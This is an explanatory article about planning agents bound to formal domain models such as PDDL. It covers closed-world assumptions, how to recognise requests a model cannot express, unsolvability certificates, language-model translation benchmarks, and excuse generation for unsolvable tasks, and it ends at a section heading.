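# How a formally constrained agent should act on requests its domain model cannot represent

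## What a planning agent's model contains and what it leaves out

A formally constrained agent is an artificial agent that may act only on plans or actions it has derived from, or checked against, an explicit formal model or rulebook. For example, when a person asks a delivery robot of this kind for something in ordinary language, a component called the translator (now usually a language model) turns the request into a formal goal. A search program called the planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the robot carries out only that sequence. Anyone who has the model can check the sequence step by step before the robot moves, but the check covers only what the model describes.

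A domain model is a formal description of a domain. It contains predicates (the properties and relations that can hold), action definitions and, for a given task, objects. The standard language for writing domain models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee led by Drew McDermott created for a 1998 planning competition. According to the committee's manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language is intended to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can be true in it, what an agent can do and what effects its actions have.

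### The classical formalism

Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, set out the simplest version, classical planning, which has no time, uncertainty or hidden information. A domain model is a pair D = (F, A), where F is a finite set of facts and A a finite set of actions. A state s is any subset of F. The facts in the subset hold, and the other facts in F do not. An action is four sets of facts:

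a = (pre⁺, pre⁻, eff⁺, eff⁻)

The preconditions are pre⁺, the facts that must hold before the action, and pre⁻, the facts that must not. The effects are eff⁺, the facts that the action makes true, and eff⁻, the facts that it makes false. The action is applicable in s exactly when pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅, and taking it produces the successor state

s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

Deletion comes first, so a fact that an action both deletes and adds holds afterwards.

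A planning task adds an initial state and a goal g ⊆ F. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied one after another from the initial state, ending in a state that contains every fact in g. This definition does not refer to any fact outside F.

Modellers rarely write F out fact by fact. They write predicates and actions with variables, and a program grounds them, which means substituting every listed object of the right type. Here is an office delivery robot in slightly abbreviated PDDL:

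```
(:types item - movable  movable room)
(:constants robot - movable)
(:predicates (at ?x - movable ?r - room)
             (holding ?i - item) (locked ?r - room))

(:action move  :parameters (?from ?to - room)
  :precondition (and (at robot ?from) (not (locked ?to)))
  :effect (and (not (at robot ?from)) (at robot ?to)))

(:action pick-up  :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at robot ?r) (at ?i ?r))
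  :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (at ?i ?r))))

(:action put-down  :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at robot ?r) (holding ?i))
  :effect (and (at ?i ?r) (not (holding ?i))))

(:objects mailroom kitchen office archive - room
          box1 box2 - item)
(:init (at robot mailroom) (at box1 mailroom)
       (at box2 kitchen) (locked archive))
(:goal (at box1 office))
```

Three movable things and four rooms give twelve "at" facts. With two "holding" facts and four "locked" facts, F has 18 members, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states, most of them absurd, such as those with box1 in every room at once. Grounding also yields 32 actions. For the goal shown, the shortest plan has three steps: pick up box1 in the mailroom, move to the office, and put box1 down. Between the first and last steps, box1 is in no room in the model, because pick-up deletes its location and only put-down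 restores one. This is harmless here but would matter to someone who asked where the box was.

Predicates have "no intrinsic meaning", according to the online guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. The initial state and the actions' effects determine a predicate's role, so renaming "locked" to "blue" throughout the code doesn't change the plans the planner returns.

### Three ways in which the model is closed

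A planning model makes at least three closed-world assumptions, about facts, objects and change, though people often speak of them as one. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

Strictly speaking, the closed-world assumption applies to facts, and treats any fact that is neither stated nor derivable as false. Reiter (1977) introduced it for question-answering systems in *On Closed World Data Bases*, using an airline's database as the example. Someone who finds no entry in which flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it does not. In a smaller example, a database lists four teachers, a, b, c and d, and records that a and b teach student B. Under ordinary logic, a query for teachers who do not teach B returns nobody, since no entry proves that c or d does not. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns c and d.

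This makes the description much shorter, because false facts usually far outnumber true ones. In the office, four facts are true at the start and fourteen are false, and the modeller writes down only the four. But Reiter noted that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain, so anyone who is unsure whether a given teacher has a given student may not use it. Reiter also showed that it can make a consistent database contradictory. If the database contains only "P holds of a or of b", neither half is provable, so both are assumed false, which contradicts the record. A planning state avoids this problem because it is a list of facts that cannot contain "or", but for the same reason the modeller cannot enter "box2 is in the kitchen or the office" in the robot's initial state. The 1998 version of PDDL has an :open-world flag that switches the assumption off, but Green and Dolejsi, in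 *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, rate planners' support for it as poor or absent, and planning with incomplete knowledge has developed as a separate line of work.

*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* (Reiter, 1984) lists the domain closure assumption separately from the closed-world assumption. Under domain closure, the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist. A robot's model could keep the closed-world assumption and drop domain closure by recording where every listed item is while leaving open whether the building holds other items. The paper also lists the unique-names assumption, under which different names always refer to different things. If a clerk enters the same carton twice, as box1 and box2, the model can contain a valid plan for having box1 in the office and box2 in the kitchen, but no robot can carry it out because one carton can't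 be in both rooms.

Closure over change means that nothing changes except what an action lists. In PDDL, as Ghallab and colleagues specify, a predicate that an action's effects do not mention keeps its truth value. This rule assumes that the robot's actions have no other effects on the facts in F and that nobody else changes those facts. Brachman and Levesque (2005) count the second assumption among the limitations of the situation calculus, a logical formalism for reasoning about action that allows only known actions and no hidden outside interventions. A caretaker who locks the office while the robot is in the kitchen violates closure over change, even if every entry in the initial state was correct.

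All three closures apply only within the model's vocabulary. "Box2 is in the office" is a member of F, so its absence from the initial state makes it false. F does not contain "the rug is dirty", so the office model assigns it no truth value, and neither it nor its negation can appear in a precondition, an effect or a goal.

### Why no model is complete

An obvious remedy is to write a better model. Three old problems from logic-based AI explain why that helps only up to a point.

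In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem, which is the problem of how to formalise everything that an action leaves unchanged. The office robot's 32 actions and 18 facts make 576 pairs, and in more than 500 of them the action does not affect the fact. Writing a separate axiom for each of these pairs is possible but tedious, and PDDL avoids it with the rule that unmentioned facts persist. This rule does not always hold in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a twenty-dollar note, which will still be there after a trip to the shop if it is in a wallet in a pocket, but may not be if it is on the shop counter.

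The qualification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's preconditions. McCarthy's example in *Circumscription* is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list grows, someone will think of another requirement. The office model is already missing a precondition, because nothing in pick-up limits how many items the robot may hold, so a plan that has it holding fifty boxes at once would pass every check. The PDDL committee's manual lets a modeller mark an action as usable only inside certain larger procedures, for cases where the full preconditions are unknown but some standard contexts are sure to satisfy them. This option depends on action expansions, a part of the language that Green and Dolejsi say hardly any planner supports.

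Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, split the qualification problem into three difficulties: the language may be unable to express some qualification, writing down all the qualifications may be infeasible even where the language suffices, and checking them all each time may take too much computation. Their proposal addresses the last two. The modeller writes general constraints (no two objects in the same place, say) and marks which of them can block which action, instead of listing every obstacle to each action. The program computes the action's result and rejects the action if the result violates a constraint marked for that action. This greatly reduces the writing and checking, but every constraint still uses the model's vocabulary. Ginsberg and Smith explicitly set aside the case where that vocabulary is inadequate, which is the case raised by a request from outside the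 model.

Effects have a matching difficulty, the ramification problem. Nobody can list everything that an action changes, because direct effects bring indirect ones. When a person walks into a room, for example, their shirt moves too. In PDDL's original example, a briefcase holds a paycheck, and the goal is to have the briefcase and a dictionary at work with the paycheck still at home. The definition of moving the briefcase includes a clause that moves everything inside it. Without that clause, the planner could send the briefcase to work with the paycheck inside, and the paycheck would still be recorded at home in the model. Ginsberg and Smith give a household example in which two floor ducts ventilate a room, and the room becomes stuffy if furniture blocks both. Their program derives the stuffiness when someone moves an object onto the second duct, but only because a modeller had included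 ducts, blockage and stuffiness.

A single omission can be a missing precondition or a missing effect, and one can't tell which from the model. Ginsberg and Smith ask whether a potato in a car's tailpipe stops the engine from starting or shoots out when the engine starts. Similarly, a chair in the office doorway might stop the robot, in which case move lacked a precondition, or the robot might push it aside, in which case move lacked an effect. With masses and forces in the model, one could work out which happens. But the more detailed actions have qualifications of their own, and Ginsberg and Smith concede that the problem persists at any level of detail short of one at which no action can ever fail.

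Modellers therefore choose which facts to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the facts in a planning domain as a very limited subset of what could vary, usually a small finite set of features that someone judged important. It compares this choice to picking variables for a statistical model, and its author knows of no systematic account of how to make it.

### What a valid plan guarantees

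A classical planner treats every domain as a puzzle, in which the only objects are those the description mentions or implies. McCarthy illustrates this convention with the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a boat for two. A listener proposes walking to a bridge upstream and, when told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, replies that it does not rule one out either. The convention excludes his bridge from the puzzle, but his objection would be reasonable at a real river. There, McCarthy argues, "no other objects" and "nothing wrong with the boat" are conjectures, which a cautious reasoner might check before setting out.

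If a plan is valid, the goal facts will therefore hold when it ends, provided that the initial state is accurate, the listed preconditions suffice for each action, the listed effects are all the effects on facts in F, and nobody else interferes. If any of these conditions fails, the plan may fail too. Even if they all hold, the guarantee covers only g. It does not cover changes that F has no facts for or errors in the translator's work, so a plan can be valid even when g does not match the request.

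A finding that no plan exists also depends on the model. Bercher and colleagues note that a flawed model can produce plans that fail in the real world and rule out plans that would work. Model repair means correcting such a model so that it satisfies given constraints, for example that a known working plan is valid.

### Four requests

Four requests put to the office robot show how differently a model can fall short.

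Request A is to take box1 into the archive, which is locked. The goal can be written as (at box1 archive), but no plan reaches it. Only put-down can place box1 in the archive, and it requires the robot to be there. Only move can bring the robot there, and it requires that the archive is not locked. No action deletes a "locked" fact, so the task is unsolvable even if a person with a key is standing next to the robot.

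Request B is to fetch an umbrella from the kitchen and bring it to the office. The robot has the right predicates and actions, and a real umbrella may well be hanging in the kitchen, but the object list doesn't include one. By domain closure, then, no umbrella exists in the model. Grounding never produced the goal (at umbrella office), so the model doesn't contain it even as a false statement. Adding the umbrella to the list as an item would add five facts to F (four for locations and one for "holding"). If the initial state also included the umbrella's starting place, the planner could find a plan.

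More is missing for Request C, which is to water the plant. A modeller could easily add the plant as an object, but the model still couldn't express the request, because it has no predicate that distinguishes a watered plant from a dry one and no action that changes anything about a plant except its location. The model could express the goal of moving the plant to another room or sending the robot to stand next to it. Both goals have valid plans, but those plans would leave the plant unwatered.

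Request D is to deliver box1 to the office, and the three-step plan above achieves it. On the actual floor, the direct way from the mailroom to the office crosses a clean rug, and the robot's wheels are muddy. A detour through the kitchen would avoid the rug but take one extra move, so a planner that prefers short plans returns the route over the rug. Both plans are valid, and in the model both end in the same state, with the robot and box1 in the office and everything else unchanged, because the model doesn't represent rugs or dirt. Planning researchers call an unrequested change like the dirtied rug a side effect. Unlike the other three requests, this one produces no error, failed search or missing name that might alert anyone.

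An agent has four possible responses to a request that its model does not cover: it can refuse, ask the person who made it, extend the model, or fall back on something other than a verified plan for the request as made.

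## Recognising a request the model cannot express

Which response fits depends on why the robot has no finished plan, and the reason is easy to misread. Suppose a simple program handles every request by looking for its goal among the facts that hold now. It finds no entry for box1 in the office, because nobody has delivered the box yet. It finds none for box2 in the office either, although nobody has looked at box2 since yesterday and a colleague may have carried it there. It finds no entry for box1 in the archive, which the robot cannot enter, and none for a watered plant, which the model has no predicate for. The output is "no" all four times, but the right verdicts differ:

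| Verdict | Office example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False now | Box1 is still in the mailroom | A plan that delivers it |
| Unknown | Box2 may have moved since yesterday | A look, or a record that the model is complete on this point |
| Unsolvable | Box1 can't get into the locked archive | A proof that no plan exists |
| Inexpressible | The model has no predicate for a watered plant | A comparison of the request with the vocabulary |

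Three checks separate these cases. The agent first matches the words of the request to the model's vocabulary. It then checks whether the model is complete on the facts concerned. Finally, it runs the planner to find a plan or prove that none exists. The order matters because each check relies on the one before. If the goal is wrong, the planner's result doesn't apply to the request, and if the initial state contains guesses, a proof based on it may not hold in the actual building. Comparing words with a list also takes little computation, while the number of states a planner may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of facts.

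### Matching words to the vocabulary

The agent looks in its domain model for an object, predicate or action that corresponds to each noun and verb in the request. It finds matches for "bring" and "office" in "bring the umbrella to the office" but none for "umbrella", and it finds none for "water" or "plant" in "water the plant". It must also check adjectives, numbers and times, since a robot whose model has no colours can't pick out the red box.

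The vocabulary is a finite list, so a program can tell with certainty that "umbrella" isn't on it. But the check also requires deciding whether the "parcel" in a request is the model's box1. That decision takes judgement about language, and in current systems the translator makes it.

A model may be unable to express a request even when it has a match for every word. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected requests for automated tests of video games, and some that can be expressed differ only slightly from others that can't. Their model of a strategy game can express building a tank and destroying an enemy vehicle with it, but not building a rifleman and having him destroy the player's own harvester. It can also express collecting 40,000 resources as fast as possible, but not harvesting 10,000 within 20 minutes.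 Another tester wanted to verify that a player can't shoot without ammunition. That requires showing that no plan lets the player shoot without it, whereas a classical goal only lists what must hold at the end of a plan.

Conditions on how the agent reaches the goal cause similar problems. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to standard planning tasks, such as requiring the agent to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. The constraints roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models, both when the models wrote plans and when they translated the task for a planner. Some of the constraints require new predicates, and others make a solvable task unsolvable. For example, the agent cannot reverse a stack of two blocks if no stack may ever be more than one block high. A translator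 that handles only the main clause of a request can therefore reach the wrong verdict.

### A valid plan for the wrong goal

When a request has no exact counterpart in the model, the translator can still produce a goal by choosing the nearest predicate. Suppose a modeller has added the plant to the office model as an item. For "water the plant", the translator might write (at plant kitchen), since kitchens have taps. The planner finds a valid plan, every step passes the check, and the robot carries the plant to the kitchen without watering it.

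A planner can immediately reject a translation that uses an undefined predicate. In experiments with household tasks, *LookPlanGraph* (2025) reports a language model that wrote (on dishwasher-1), although "on" was not among the predicates listed in the prompt. The same kind of system also misused a real predicate by putting a carton "inside" a floor. *TESS* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the translator was told to move a bag so that it "sits on" a shoe rack and wrongly chose the predicate sitting_on. According to its error analysis, such mistakes can leave the planner without a plan or produce a plan that misses the real goal. The second outcome gives no warning, because the planner still returns a plan.

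Correct syntax does little to rule out this risk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models wrote syntactically valid PDDL 96.1% of the time on Planetarium, a benchmark for translating natural language into PDDL, but that translations capture the intended meaning much less reliably. For open-ended tasks, it found no study with a semantic error rate below 10%.

Automatic retries also miss the problem if only a visible failure triggers them. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025), language models could revise their programs after an error or after the solver found no plan, but not after a wrong plan, which was the most persistent kind of failure. When the request really is unsolvable, such a loop may even replace a correct goal that has no plan with a wrong goal that has one. An agent that retries should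 therefore treat "no plan" as a possibly correct result.

### How often translators accept and refuse wrongly

Balyo and colleagues measured how well language models recognise inexpressible requests. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals for eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on video games. The domain models could express half of the goals. More than half of the goals came from people who had never modelled in PDDL or seen the domain models, so the wording is probably close to that of ordinary users.

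Six language models released in 2025 each received one prompt per goal. The prompt contained the domain model, a list of objects with their types, and the request. The models had to return either a formal goal or a short explanation beginning "Goal cannot be expressed".

| Language model | Correct | False acceptances (of 45) | False refusals (of 45) | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
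| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last three columns omit some errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94% implies five mistakes in 90, but the table shows only three. The other two were presumably expressible goals that it translated wrongly, which is how a valid plan for the wrong goal arises. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made one such mistake.

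An earlier version of the prompt led to many more false acceptances. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible: the formalism can't state it, the domain has no matching predicate or function, an object is missing, or the request is too ambiguous. They published no figures for the earlier prompt, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but a related result makes the effect plausible. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models' detection of problems without a solution collapsed when the prompt no longer offered an explicit way to report that none exists.

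The team also removed the initial state from the prompt because long problem files lowered accuracy. This fits the order of the checks, since the translator needs the vocabulary, but not the position of every box, to judge whether a goal is expressible.

The scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, nobody graded the explanations, so any response that declared an inexpressible goal inexpressible counted as correct. A language model could have rejected "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" by wrongly claiming that the game had no bots and still have scored the point. Second, the inexpressible goals all came from the game domains, and many were far outside the vocabulary, such as testing keyboard shortcuts or loading saved games. Near misses like the player's own harvester are probably harder to catch, but the published results don't report them separately.

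In practice the error counts also depend on how common inexpressible requests are. Claude Opus 4 accepted 3 of 45 inexpressible goals and refused 1 of 45 expressible ones. Suppose a robot with these error rates receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are inexpressible:

- It wrongly accepts 100 × 3/45 ≈ 7.
- It wrongly refuses 900 × 1/45 = 20.

It refuses about 113 requests in all, and about 18% of those refusals are mistakes, even though it refuses only 2% of expressible requests. The estimate of false acceptances is rough, because 3 false acceptances in 45 cases is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 18%.

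### Recording where the model is complete

Once a goal is expressed in the model's vocabulary, the agent must check whether it knows the facts the goal depends on. The closed-world assumption treats every missing fact as false, which is risky in a building where people move things. Treating every missing fact as unknown is safer but slow, because the agent may keep looking for things it has already ruled out.

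Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, took a middle course with local closed-world knowledge (LCW), a record of the particular topics on which the agent's information is complete. Their agent was a program that carried out file-management tasks on a UNIX computer by issuing commands. It kept one database of facts with their truth values and another of formulas LCW(Φ), each meaning that the first database contains every true instance of Φ. It looked up a fact as follows:

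1. If the first database contains the fact, return the value recorded there.
2. If it doesn't, but the second database implies LCW for that fact, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

The command "ls -a", for example, lists every file in a folder. After running it on the folder /tex, the agent recorded the files it found and added LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), meaning that it now knew all the files there. It could then conclude that the file foo was not in /tex, without storing an entry for every absent file. Before the command, whether foo was in /tex would have been "unknown".

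The office robot could do the same. If it scans the kitchen and can recognise everything there, it may record LCW(at(x, kitchen)). When someone later asks for an umbrella from the kitchen, the robot can answer "there is none" based on an inspection, not just a convention. For a room it hasn't scanned, it should return "unknown".

Actions can destroy this knowledge as well as create it. Compressing one file makes its length unknown, so the agent no longer knows the lengths of all the files in that folder. Moving a new file into the folder can have the same effect. Golden and colleagues' planner protects the knowledge that a later step needs, for instance by measuring the new file. This matters most for goals about "all" of something. To print all the files in a folder, the agent first makes sure it knows every file there, then plans to print each one.

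In tests on 22 problems, nine of which had no solution, the agent executed 55 steps with LCW and 724 without it. On 14 solvable problems, it executed 55 steps with LCW and 140 without it. The larger saving on the first set fits Golden and colleagues' observation that the agent gave up quickly on unachievable goals when it had LCW, and otherwise kept searching for a fact that might help. The true saving on the first set was probably even larger, because the version without LCW ran out of time on eight of the 22 problems.

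LCW statements cannot record exceptions. Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, describe an agent that knows the format of every file in /tex except fig. The agent can't claim to know exactly which files in /tex are PostScript, so it must drop the whole LCW statement and lose what it knew about the other files. Their PSIPLAN formalism lets it record instead that /tex contains no PostScript files except a.ps and possibly fig.

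A warehouse example in their later paper, *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, shows how such a record changes. A robot may lift only boxes without fragile contents, and it starts with this statement:

[¬Box(c) ∨ ¬In(g, c) ∨ ¬Fragile(g) except {c = FragileStuff}]

In words, no box contains anything fragile, except possibly the one marked FragileStuff. When someone brings in Box10 with unknown contents, the robot adds {c = Box10} to the exceptions. It may still lift Box5, and it can tell that it must inspect Box10 before lifting it. Babaian and Schmolze proved that this reasoning, unlike LCW reasoning, finds every conclusion that follows from the record. They also proved that it stays efficient as long as the individual statements are small.

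Both systems assume that the agent's information is correct and that nobody changes the world without its knowledge. Golden and colleagues relaxed this in their UNIX agent by giving beliefs expiry dates. An office robot would need something similar, since a scan of the kitchen from before lunch is little evidence of its state afterwards. Neither system helps with the dry plant, because a record of where knowledge is complete uses the same predicates as the rest of the model. An agent without a predicate for "watered" can't even record that it doesn't know whether the plant has been watered.

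### A plan or a proof that none exists

The planner runs last. If it returns a plan, anyone can check the plan by applying its steps. If it reports that no plan exists, the agent needs another kind of evidence, because the planner might have a bug. If it runs out of time, a plan may or may not exist, so the agent shouldn't report that the request is impossible.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, describe a proof that an independent program can check. It consists of a set S of states with three properties:

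- S contains the initial state.
- S contains no goal state.
- Every action that is applicable in a state in S leads to another state in S.

If a set of states S contains the starting state but no goal state, and no action leads out of S, then no plan can reach the goal. One example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person pushes boxes but can't pull them. A box against the outer wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. If the box's target is not along that wall, the states with the box against the wall form such a set.

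Request A, to take box1 into the locked archive, has a short certificate. Let S be the set of states in which the archive is locked and neither the robot nor box1 is in it. S contains the initial state and no goal state. No action leads out of S, because no action unlocks anything and the five actions that could put the robot or box1 in the archive are not applicable in any state in S. The three conditions that define S cover 32,768 of the 262,144 states, and a checker can test them against each action without listing the states.

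Every unsolvable classical task has a certificate of this kind, but it may be too large to produce or check. With one search method, Eriksson and colleagues' planner found 212 tasks unsolvable within its time and memory limits and produced certificates for 136 of them, of which the checker verified 123. With another method, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to tasks in which actions take time and can overlap.

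A certificate doesn't rule out possibilities outside the model, such as the colleague with a key. The agent can next search for small changes that would make the unsolvable task solvable, which planning researchers call "excuses".

### When a language model judges that no plan exists

Many agents have no planner and leave this judgement to a language model. Older language models were poor planners, but the best ones no longer are. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created tasks, against 234 for the strongest classical planner. However, finding a plan is a separate skill from recognising that none exists.

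*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks in plain language and checked every result against a hidden PDDL model. Ten were solvable tasks made unsolvable by a small change, such as removing the only truck in a destination city or lowering a server's capacity below its required load. Four language models tried the tasks, writing a whole plan in advance with six prompting strategies and acting step by step with three agent designs. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

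The systems declared the task unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. Of the 22 correct declarations made in advance, 13 concerned a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. Agents that acted step by step usually went ahead until they tried an impossible action. Across 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the systems made only one false claim of unsolvability. A declaration that a task was unsolvable was therefore nearly always right, but the absence of one was very little evidence that the task could be solved.

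These results don't carry over to current models. The team deliberately chose older models without built-in reasoning (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0), and *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) found much better detection in newer ones. Its benchmark has 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, of which 256 are infeasible, often narrowly, as when 187 units are needed but only 186 are available. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 99.6% of the infeasible problems and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the feasible ones. For GPT-6 Luna, the rates were 92.2% and 2.6% respectively, while several small open models caught under 10% of the infeasible problems.

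Models seem to recognise infeasible problems much better when they reason before answering. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-27B flagged 64.1% of the infeasible problems but also 41.0% of the feasible ones, so much of its apparent skill came from answering "infeasible" too often. With reasoning on, it flagged 90.2% of the infeasible problems and 2.0% of the feasible ones. Training matters too, as *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) found that models did not learn to detect unsolvable problems unless the training data included some.

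BANGLAPLAN's prompts state every relevant constraint, so it tests whether a model recognises unsolvable tasks, not inexpressible requests. For a formally constrained agent, the language model's skill matters more at the vocabulary check, where no certificate is available, than at the last check, where the planner can often supply a proof. A proof is better evidence than the judgement of a language model that is right 99.6% of the time.

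### Whether anyone can certify that nothing is missing

All three checks use the model to judge a request, so none can show that the model contains everything relevant. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing can show this in an open, changing world. The paper is about software, but its argument applies equally to planning. It calls the difference between an environment model and the real world the model gap. Certifying that the gap is closed would require showing that the model represents every condition that could affect whether the outcome is acceptable. Reasoning within the model can't show this, because the claim is about what the model leaves out, and the same problem applies to a more detailed model. Real-world testing covers only the conditions that testers are able to create, and conditions change afterwards. People can therefore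 narrow the gap, but they generally can't certify that it is closed.

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for bounded cases. A model can cover every case for an 8-bit adder if the task is only to produce the correct sum of two inputs under fixed Boolean rules, because that definition excludes everything else, including heat, timing and faulty parts. A fixed version of a video game is a harder case, but its rules are program code, so someone could in principle prove that a planning model matches them. The model would then cover every question about the rules until the next update. The argument therefore seems sound for offices and warehouses but weaker for software environments that nobody changes.

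The argument is also about certainty, and an agent can do a lot without it. If a robot makes 3,000 deliveries and careful inspection finds no damage, the true rate of damage is probably below one in 1,000, as long as conditions stay the same. The argument doesn't affect the exact part of the vocabulary check either, since a program can still certify that "watered" is not among the model's predicates.

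It does affect cases where nothing in the request points outside the model. Request D, the delivery across the clean rug, passes all three checks, so mud on the rug may be the first sign that the model lacks something.

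## Finding what is missing and refusing with a reason

A certificate shows that Request A has no plan, but not what would have to change for a plan to exist. The person who wants box1 in the archive would rather hear that the archive is locked, and the agent needs a separate search to find that out.

### Excuses

Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues designed such a search in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010) after working on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the vision system missed an object on a table, a task that needed the object had no plan. They wanted the robot to tell its user what had gone wrong by giving an excuse, such as that it could tidy the kitchen table if the kitchen door were unlocked. An excuse could change only the initial state or the set of objects.

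Dropping part of the goal or adding an action can also make a task solvable. Göbelbecker and colleagues ruled out dropping goals because ignoring a goal rarely explains anything. They set aside adding actions because there are far more ways to change the actions than the initial state, although they conceded that a missing "unlock" action may sometimes be the better explanation.

Let a task have objects C, initial state s₀ and goal g. An excuse is a set of objects C′ and an initial state s′ that meet three conditions:

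- C ⊆ C′, so an excuse may add objects but not remove them.
- s′ differs from s₀ only in variables that can't contribute to the goal. A variable contributes if setting it could, by itself, turn a state in which g is false into one in which g is true.
- The task with C′, s′ and g has a plan.

Without the second condition, the easiest excuse would always be that the goal had already come true.

The paper's main example, KEYS, has three rooms. The robot is in room 0 and must get to room 1. Door 1 leads from room 0 to room 1, door 2 leads from room 0 to room 2, and both are locked. Key 1 opens door 1 but is in room 2, and key 2 opens door 2 but is in room 1. Each key is behind the door that the other key opens, so the task is unsolvable. Many changes would make it solvable, such as unlocking either door, putting either key in room 0, handing the robot a key or supplying a new one.

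Göbelbecker and colleagues first narrow these down by requiring an excuse to be acceptable, meaning that no other excuse consists of only some of its changes. Moving both keys to room 0 is an excuse but not an acceptable one, because moving either key alone is enough.

They then ask whether one excuse explains another. "Door 1 is unlocked" is acceptable, but a listener may wonder why the robot didn't unlock door 1 itself, which it could have done if key 1 had been in room 0. To test this formally, they take the plan that excuse X makes possible and make its starting conditions a new goal. Excuse Y is at least as good as X if Y is also an acceptable excuse for this new task, and better if the reverse doesn't hold. Chains of such explanations usually end at static facts, which no action can change.

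In KEYS, however, the chain is circular. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch key 1, open door 1 and pick up key 2. If the robot held key 2, it could unlock door 2. Each excuse explains the other, so Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse good if no excuse is better or if it belongs to such a cycle. By this definition, even "door 1 is unlocked" seems to count as good, because with door 1 open the robot could collect key 2 and unlock door 2. Yet they describe that excuse as unsatisfactory, so the definition doesn't quite match their intuition.

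A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest total cost, where the modeller has set a cost for each kind of change.

A simple excuse for Request A is that the archive is not locked. This excuse changes one fact and has no further explanation, because no action in the office model affects "locked". But the office model also allows a nonsensical excuse of the same size, because it records locations as separate true-or-false facts. Adding (at robot archive) to the initial state puts the robot in the mailroom and the archive at once, so it could pick up box1 in one room and put it down in the other without moving. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid this by giving each movable thing a single location variable, which can have only one value at a time.

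### Searching for an excuse with a planner

An ordinary planner can find excuses if a program first rewrites the task:

1. For each fact that might belong in a good excuse, the program adds a change action that alters it. It also adds a few spare objects of each type, with actions that bring them into use.
2. It adds a fact called "started", which is false at first. Every ordinary action makes it true, and every change action requires it to be false, so all the changes must come at the beginning of the plan.
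3. It makes the change actions so expensive that a shorter plan can never compensate for a costlier set of changes.

The planner then solves the rewritten task. For Request A, it would return four steps: change the archive to unlocked, pick up box1, move to the archive, and put box1 down. The first step is the excuse, and the other three are the plan that would work if the archive were unlocked.

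Göbelbecker and colleagues proved that an optimal solution always gives an acceptable excuse, and that the excuse is perfect if it changes only static facts. If the excuse changes anything else, their program treats those changes as a new goal and searches again until it completes a cycle or finds no further excuse.

If an excuse may add any number of objects, no algorithm can always determine whether an excuse exists. In the proof, the new objects serve as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm that detected excuses could therefore also detect whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. If the number of new objects may grow only polynomially with the size of the task, looking for an excuse is in the same complexity class as looking for a plan. For classical planning, that class is PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount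 of memory.

The team tested the method on 17 competition problems about parcel delivery, planetary rovers and storage, deleting facts or necessary objects at random in four rounds. A fast search, which doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost excuse, took a few seconds on most of them. On one delivery problem, after the fourth round, it took about a second to find an excuse with cost 5.5, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one with cost 4.5. Storage problems were much harder, partly because change actions can alter the warehouse layout, so the planner can no longer treat it as fixed. The fast search took up to 13 minutes on some of these and found no excuse for the two largest within the 30-minute limit. These times come from 2010 hardware, but a robot in conversation would probably still need the fast search, and would sometimes ask for more than necessary.

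### Where excuses stop

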